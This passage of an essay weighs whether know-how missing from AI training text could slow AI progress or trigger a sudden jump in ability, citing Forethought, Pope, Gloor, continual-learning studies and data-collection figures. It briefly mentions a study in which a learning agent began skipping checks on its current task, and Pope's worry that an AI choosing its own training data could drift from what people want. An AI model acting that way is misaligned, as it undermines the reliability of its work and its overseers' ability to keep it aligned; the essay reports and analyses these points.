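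He gives two reasons why simulation can't replace deployment. The first is that a system that has never had access to the real task can't tell whether it is getting better at it. A high score on a hypothetical test called RestaurantBench, for example, would not prove that the system could run a restaurant. The second, which comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that markets reveal what millions of people know and want through their actions, so some of that information doesn't exist until somebody offers them something.

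The first reason applies to almost any skill that nobody has described well, because whoever builds the simulator has to know what to include. The TEA laser builders, for example, would have left out the length of the lead. The second reason matters less for skills that people already have. Closing a company's books doesn't depend much on what strangers turn out to want, though selling and negotiating do.

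A system can also build its own simulator from real experience, a possibility Reed doesn't discuss. *Dissolving* describes EfficientZero V2, a program that learns to predict how a video game will respond and uses the predictions to plan its moves. After about two hours of play at each of 26 Atari games, it beat the human benchmark on 15 of them. It did badly when rewards were rare, scoring about 100 at Private Eye, where the human scored almost 70,000.

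Another program, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in the game Minecraft by practising entirely inside a simulator that it had learned from 2,500 hours of recorded play. Its developers also found that it could learn most of how actions affect the game when only 100 of those hours included the players' keystrokes and mouse movements. If that carried over to real work, a system might learn much of what its actions do from a large amount of video and a little detailed recording. But Minecraft doesn't simulate physical properties like the friction and stickiness of dough.

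### Forethought's reply

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is the most detailed argument on the other side. It distinguishes three kinds of shortage.

| Shortage | What developers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | More data like the data they have | More encyclopedia articles |
| Quality | Better demonstrations of skills already in the data | Experts' step-by-step solutions to hard problems |
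| Coverage | Data on skills that are missing from the data | How to operate the machines in a factory |

Unwritten know-how is a problem mostly because training data doesn't cover it. Forethought accepts that today's models would need a vast number of examples of every job, and that a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. But it expects that once AI can do that research, the AI will invent a learning method that needs no more examples than a person does. The new method might rely on learning within a prompt, on practice data that the AI generates from a few real examples, or on something nobody has thought of. Forethought is unsure whether a network trained from scratch could ever learn from that few examples.

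Its central claim is that learning algorithms transfer between fields even though trained networks don't. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's method could learn either game. Transformers, the type of network behind language models, also work for images and robot control, though engineers designed them for text. Human learning evolved among hunters, and people now use it to study string theory.

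Only the human example really supports Forethought's argument, which needs a method that can learn a new field from little data. AlphaZero learned games that a computer can simulate perfectly, and according to Byrnes it played 40 million games against itself, so the method that transferred was very inefficient. The transformer still needs plenty of data in each new field. People learn new trades from little data, which shows that such a method can exist, but not that AI researchers will find it by working on digital tasks.

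Forethought argues that with such a method, collecting the data would be quick. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head cameras for four months, giving about 300 years of experience, or several whole careers. But the estimate assumes that the whole world cooperates. The recordings would also show other people's practice, not the AI's own, and would leave out touch. For know-how specific to one role, Forethought expects the AI to shadow the person in that role, as an apprentice would, which would take longer.

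Forethought is less sure that companies would share their data, since AI suppliers now win customers by promising never to train on it. It suggests that an AI company could pay more than the data is worth to its owner, or train a separate model that only the owner could use. It admits that owners may not trust such a deal, employees may resist and some companies will be slow. It guesses that AI would still learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of the breakthrough in AI research.

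### The premise in dispute

Reed and Forethought both think that AI companies lack data on most jobs and that the data has to come from the real world. They disagree about whether AI researchers can use tasks inside a data centre to develop a learning method that quickly learns unfamiliar jobs outside it.

Reed says evolution had a varied set of real problems, and he doubts that anyone could tell a good method from a bad one without such a set. Forethought replies that evolution never tested its method on algebra or accountancy, while AI companies can check theirs on tasks ranging from computer games to government IT systems, and on some physical tasks. Patel and Greenblatt disagreed about the same point in their interview. Patel said it was an empirical question how much skill would transfer from checkable tasks to jobs such as running a company.

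Forethought's reply seems convincing for office work, because giving a system an unfamiliar accounting program is a fair test of whether it can learn such programs. It is less convincing for kneading or nursing, where feedback comes through touch or from other people, because few digital tasks provide similar feedback.

### Systems that keep learning after deployment

By 2026, researchers were testing whether AI agents could improve at work they were already doing. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) distinguishes two ways to do this. An agent can add to a store of information outside the model, or training can change the model's weights, and the two can be combined.

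The first way can produce large gains. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with fixed weights saved what it learned from task outcomes and subsequent corrections. Using Mistral Large, it succeeded on the first attempt 2.6 times as often as a version that could look things up but not learn. It also solved 22 of 84 tasks that it had previously failed.

But current systems still learn unreliably. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) found that agents often read too much into what they had just seen, or failed to apply earlier lessons to later tasks. Systems with specially designed memories did worse than those that kept past experience in the prompt.

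Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) compared the two ways directly in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*. They gave a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 109 tasks in four settings: one project's code, one set of applications, one database and a simulated laboratory. The agent made 16 attempts at each new task, and the researchers scored those attempts before the agent could learn from them, so any improvement had to come from earlier tasks in the same setting.

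Without learning, the agent succeeded 28.8% of the time. Keeping records of its earlier attempts in the prompt raised this to 49.4%, and also updating its weights with GRPO raised it to 51.6%. On these tasks, most of the benefit of practice didn't require changing the network, contrary to what the saxophone example might suggest. The agent spent less time looking things up, but it also began to skip checks on the current task, as experienced workers sometimes do. GRPO partly corrected this.

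The agent probably learned mostly how each setting worked, such as where a database kept its information. The developers in METR's first trial complained that models lacked this kind of knowledge about their projects. Learning it isn't much like learning to knead dough or play an instrument, and a larger model might benefit either more or less from the same practice. In the closest physical example, GPT-6.2 Astra had five practice attempts at each task with the simulated robot, but its scores don't show how much it learned from them.

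Updating a model from ordinary use is harder than updating it from scored tasks. *Sleep-Time Training* (2026) proposes training a personal agent overnight on the day's work, but warns that the raw records are unsuitable. For example, a user may give up on a task without saying what went wrong, or accept a bad answer.

If these methods improve, deployment could supply much of the missing know-how. Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who let models train on their work, and perhaps to deny their best models to those who refuse. That would pressure firms to share the data that Forethought fears they will keep to themselves. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks no special breakthrough is necessary, because the way larger versions of existing systems learn will eventually be indistinguishable from the way people do.

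To test the disputed premise directly, researchers could take a learning method developed only on digital tasks, put it in an unfamiliar workplace beside a human trainee, and count how many attempts each needed to become competent. Mirtaheri and colleagues compared agents only with other versions of the same agent, so their results can't show how close the agents' learning came to a person's.

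## Would the missing know-how produce a sudden jump in AI ability?

If AI researchers find a method that learns an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does, AI systems could soon gain much of the know-how missing from their training text. Some AI safety researchers worry about a "sharp left turn", a sudden, broad rise in AI ability that alignment methods (techniques for making AI behave as its developers intend) fail to keep up with. They often cite human history, because human abilities rose enormously while human brains changed little. In 2023 the researcher Quintin Pope argued that this history gives no reason to expect a similar jump in AI.

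### Pope's argument

The argument has five steps.

1. Before culture, almost everything an animal learned disappeared when it died, and only its genes reached the next generation.
2. Brains learn far faster than evolution changes genes.
3. Once humans could pass on enough of what they had learned, knowledge accumulated across generations, and human ability rose suddenly by evolution's standards.
4. AI developers don't waste learning in this way. They put most of their computing power into training one large model, whose weights keep what it learns.
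5. So no comparable resource is waiting for release, and the human jump is not evidence that AI will have one.

Pope supports the second step with a rough calculation. He assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 updates a second × 20 years ≈ 1.2 billion updates

1.2 billion ÷ 10,000 = 120,000 updates preserved per generation

He guesses that culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn. Evolution makes one update per generation, so he concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster.

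The units are questionable, since half a second of learning in one brain and a generation of natural selection across a species may carry very different amounts of information. But the argument depends only on the ratio being large, and it would still be about 1,200 if culture preserved one part in ten million of what ten people learned, or one part in a million of what one person learned. Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, disputes the history, arguing that animals were already passing on learned behaviour and that nobody knows what made human culture take off.

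The fourth step has an apparent exception, because developers usually train a new model from scratch and discard the old one's weights. Pope replies that little is lost, because each leading model uses so much more computing than the last. If each used ten times as much as the one before, all of a model's predecessors together would have used only a ninth as much as it did (1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 and so on). He also cites a training method whose inner learning process used 10 to 40 times as much computing as its outer one. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner process and got about the same results. Evolution differs from both cases because it left a billion updates per lifetime almost unused.

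### An unfinished collection

Pope's argument shows that training doesn't throw away what a model learns, but not that the model has had access to everything people know. If text holds only part of what humans have learned and passed on, AI has so far acquired only part of it, and gaining the rest could still produce a sudden jump in ability.

Pope's own account of human history strengthens this objection. He thinks people became good at so many things because each generation had more and better "training data" than the last, and he sees no reason to expect sudden gains in breadth unless the data is extended. Recording a thousand trades for the first time would extend it.

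Models also usually lose what they work out in a conversation, so they still waste some learning, much as Pope's early humans did. His fourth step therefore describes training more accurately than everyday use.

Pope names two possible routes to fast progress: AIs that do AI research and AIs that seek out new training data. In the second case, an AI trying to get better at bioengineering might run a very fast cycle of experiments and analysis. He expects this route to produce a smaller jump than human culture did, because it wouldn't suddenly release a learning process many orders of magnitude faster than the one before. The AI would also have to gather data from each new field before it became competent there. Developers could study early versions and correct them.

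He nonetheless considers this the riskier of the two routes. A model's values depend much more on its training data than on its design, and an AI that repeatedly chose its own data might drift away from what people want. He thinks developers could manage the risk, and a rise in ability alone would not disprove that.

### Unused data and unused culture

In an online discussion that followed Pope's argument, participants asked whether the world has a "culture overhang", a stock of accumulated human culture that AI could suddenly exploit. One participant distinguished this from a data overhang by imagining a world in 1500 that had recorded and labelled everything people did for thousands of years. An AI there would have a huge amount of data, but it could learn only what people knew in 1500, which did not include how to make an antibiotic.

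Today's missing know-how is often in the opposite position, because the skill exists and the data doesn't.

| Example | What exists | What would make it useful to an AI |
|---|---|---|
| A firm's instructions for closing its books | Know-how and a private record | Permission |
| The pressure of a baker's hands | Know-how with almost no record | Sensors and a baker's time |
| The ten-thousandth hour of video of the same seam | A record with little new know-how | Probably nothing |
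| Good advice in a book that the model has read but doesn't apply | Know-how and a record, already in the corpus | A better learner |

AI could gain a lot of know-how at once if developers got permission to use existing records, or if a better model could learn more from them. The baker's skill would take longer, because someone has to make the recordings first.

The person who started the discussion suggested that culture has become easy for humans to learn, and that AI may find it easy for the same reasons. AI would then catch up with human knowledge quickly but struggle to go further. This prediction has not held in mathematics, though it may hold better in fields where a computer can't check the answers.

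### Gloor's threshold

The researcher Lukas Gloor expects a jump in AI ability to come from culture that is already in models' training data. He distinguishes what a learner knows from its learning potential, and thinks small differences in potential can grow very large. A child who is slightly more curious than a classmate may score 100% on a test when the classmate scores 95%. But the curious child reads more, chooses better books and connects more of what they contain, and by the end of university the gap between the two is large.

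Gloor imagines uploading his 12-year-old self into a computer, copying him, and giving the copies a thousand years of subjective time to study the internet. He thinks they would probably produce nothing very useful. He sees some chance of an extremely useful result with his 19-year-old self, because those copies might be mature enough to plan, divide up the work and recognise good ideas. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could read a book on human biases without looking for biases in its own reasoning. Gloor suspects that a somewhat better learner would suddenly be able to separate the good ideas from the bad in everything it had read.

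Gloor's threshold is plausible, but his evidence for it is mostly intuition about people. Developers can also get some of the benefit gradually, by using today's models to select better training text for the next ones. His mechanism also works only on what is in the corpus, so a model that suddenly understood every baking book would still have no record of how hard to press the dough. It might learn that from far fewer loaves than before, though, so the jump could make the missing know-how much easier to collect.

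*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Steven Byrnes's 2025 review of the debate, uses "sharp left turn" to mean the arrival of AI that can keep learning on its own without limit. Byrnes points out that people have had much the same brains for 100,000 years, yet they went from stone tools to nuclear weapons without anyone giving them a corpus. An AI with this ability could rediscover unwritten skills instead of collecting them. But people needed a very long time to make those discoveries, partly because experiments in the physical world are slow.

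### What a sudden jump would require

For the missing know-how itself to cause a sudden, broad jump, four conditions would have to hold together:

- The missing part is large.
- It is valuable to an AI that already has the written part.
- Someone can collect it quickly.
- One change makes it usable in many fields.

Text corpora probably lack a large amount of know-how, although nobody has measured how much. But the amount is a weak guide to how much adding it would improve AI ability. For example, models learned to program well from the small share of the world's code that is public.

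The missing know-how has clear commercial value. Companies that supply AI developers with experts' work and practice tasks earn billions of dollars a year, as Patel noted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. But a broad jump in ability would require skills where learning one helps with others. Early humans, for example, used fire to cook and later to harden clay and smelt metal. Learning kneading, nursing and bookkeeping would make a model useful in three more trades but would not obviously make it better at designing chips. Unwritten know-how about chip factories or AI research, however, could speed up AI development itself.

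Some of this know-how has also become less valuable to AI because models have found other ways to get the same results, as they seem to have done with choosing experiments in TasteVal. Recordings of people are also limited because, as Forethought points out, examples from human experts can raise the quality of training data only to about the level of the best humans, after which AI has to make better examples itself. An AI that matched the best person in each of a thousand trades would still be far more broadly skilled than any person, since nobody masters more than a few.

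### How fast companies are recording work

Collection of video showing people doing physical tasks sped up greatly in 2026. *一小时10元，她把自己卖给机器人* (易, 2026) describes a Chinese garment factory that pays workers an extra 10 yuan an hour (about $1.40) to wear a head-mounted camera while they sew. In August, the robot company Figure launched an app that pays people to film themselves cooking and tidying. By October, Figure had received 37.5 million clips from 112 countries.

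The start-up Memories.ai says it recorded more than 1 million hours of first-person video in one month and aims to have more than 10 million by March 2027 (Shao, 2026, *In the Race for Robot Training Data*). Gasgoo's *JD.com Aggressively Bets on Embodied Intelligence* reports that the Chinese retailer JD.com plans to collect 5 million hours in a year and more than 10 million in two. JD.com wants about 600,000 people to take part, so each would need to record only about 17 hours over the two years.

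Those hours are not equally useful. 易 notes that repeated recordings add little, and video still misses force and touch. Shawn Shen, who runs Memories.ai, told Shao that customers increasingly want a wider range of tasks, workplaces and camera angles. They also ask for wrist cameras, because a head camera may miss the moment a hand touches an object.

The speed condition holds fairly well for work that a camera or screen recorder can capture, but less well for touch and for records that firms are reluctant to share. But once a company has trained a skill into a model, others may not need to collect the same data. Patel thinks open models trail the leading ones by only about four months because their developers can train on the leading models' answers.

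### Many small gains or one large one

So far, new data has mostly improved AI one skill at a time. Patel describes job advertisements for specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to write realistic securities filings, and consultants to produce market research. If every trade needs its own effort like this, models will gain the missing know-how gradually, even if there is an enormous amount of it.

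Results from robots also look gradual. NVIDIA found that average task completion more than doubled, steadily and predictably, as it increased the human video used to train its GR00T N1.7 robot model from 1,000 to 20,000 hours. Twenty times as much data is about 4.3 doublings, so each doubling raised completion by an average of at least 17%. The later GR00T 2 used more than 400,000 hours, and according to 易, its average progress through 72 tasks rose from 50% to 70%, which is a substantial gain but not a sudden mastery of physical work.

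A smooth average can hide sudden gains on particular tasks. More importantly, these results come from today's learning methods, and the argument for a jump assumes that a better method will replace them. If robotics mainly lacks a method that learns as people do, as Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, that method might also work for accounting and nursing.

Models could also become better learners gradually. *The next paradigm*, on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, argues that a model's efficiency during training matters little, because developers pay for training once and then use the model billions of times. Its ability to learn within a session matters more, and this has been improving steadily. If this trend continues, each new model will need somewhat fewer examples of an unfamiliar job than the last, and no single release will supply all the missing know-how at once.

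In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed testing how well training on easily collected data, such as games and simulated environments, transfers to messier real tasks such as booking flights. Strong transfer would make one broad change more likely. Of the four conditions, this one has the least evidence, but it is also the only one that a single discovery could satisfy.

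### Ten months or three days

A toy example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the learner. Suppose the economy has 1,000 occupations with missing know-how, and companies together record 10 million useful hours of work a month. Suppose also that today's learners need 100,000 recorded hours for each occupation, while a human-like learner needs 1,000.

Today's learners: 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million hours, or ten months of recording

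Human-like learner: 1,000 × 1,000 = 1 million hours, or about three days

The invented rate is ten times what Memories.ai says it recorded in a month. At real rates, both times would be longer, but the second would still be short.

| Hours recorded | Time for today's learners | Time for a human-like learner |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million a month (invented) | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1 million a month (Memories.ai's reported first month) | 8 years 4 months | 1 month |
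| 5 million a year (JD.com's plan for its first year) | 20 years | 10 weeks |

Money would not be much of an obstacle. 易 reports that data recorded without a robot sells for 100 to 300 yuan an hour. At those prices, 100 million hours would cost 10 to 30 billion yuan, or roughly $1.5 billion to $4 billion, and 1 million hours would cost a hundredth as much.

By the time a human-like learner existed, companies might already have the million hours of recordings. The know-how would then be a true data overhang. Developers would still need time to train and test the system, but not to collect the data.

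The three-day figure assumes that a learner can get everything it needs from recordings, which companies can make in parallel. But when each practice attempt depends on the result of the last, the attempts have to happen in sequence. A bakery chain can test a thousand loaves at once, but if the learner has to taste today's bread before deciding what to change tomorrow, adding ovens won't shorten the wait. The minimum time is the number of rounds multiplied by the wait for each result.

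Suppose the human-like learner needs 20 rounds of practice in each occupation after watching the recordings. The number of rounds is again invented, and the waits are approximate.

| Work | Wait for each result | Time for 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Baking bread | 1 day | 20 days |
| Glazing and firing a pot | 3 days | 2 months |
| Closing a company's monthly books | 1 month | 1 year 8 months |
| Growing wheat | 1 year | 20 years |

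Some of these times could be much shorter. The learner could practise on old ledgers whose correct results are already known, and farms in both hemispheres would give it two harvests a year. It could also learn from many companies' accounts in the same month, which might reduce the number of rounds it needed. Reed expects most of the missing data to come only from slow interaction with the real world. If so, many occupations would be slow to learn, more like growing wheat than baking bread.

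Even if one discovery made all 1,000 occupations learnable on the same day, the AI would therefore master them at different times. It might become a competent baker within a month, but as a farmer it might still be waiting for its second harvest after it had closed twenty sets of books as an accountant.
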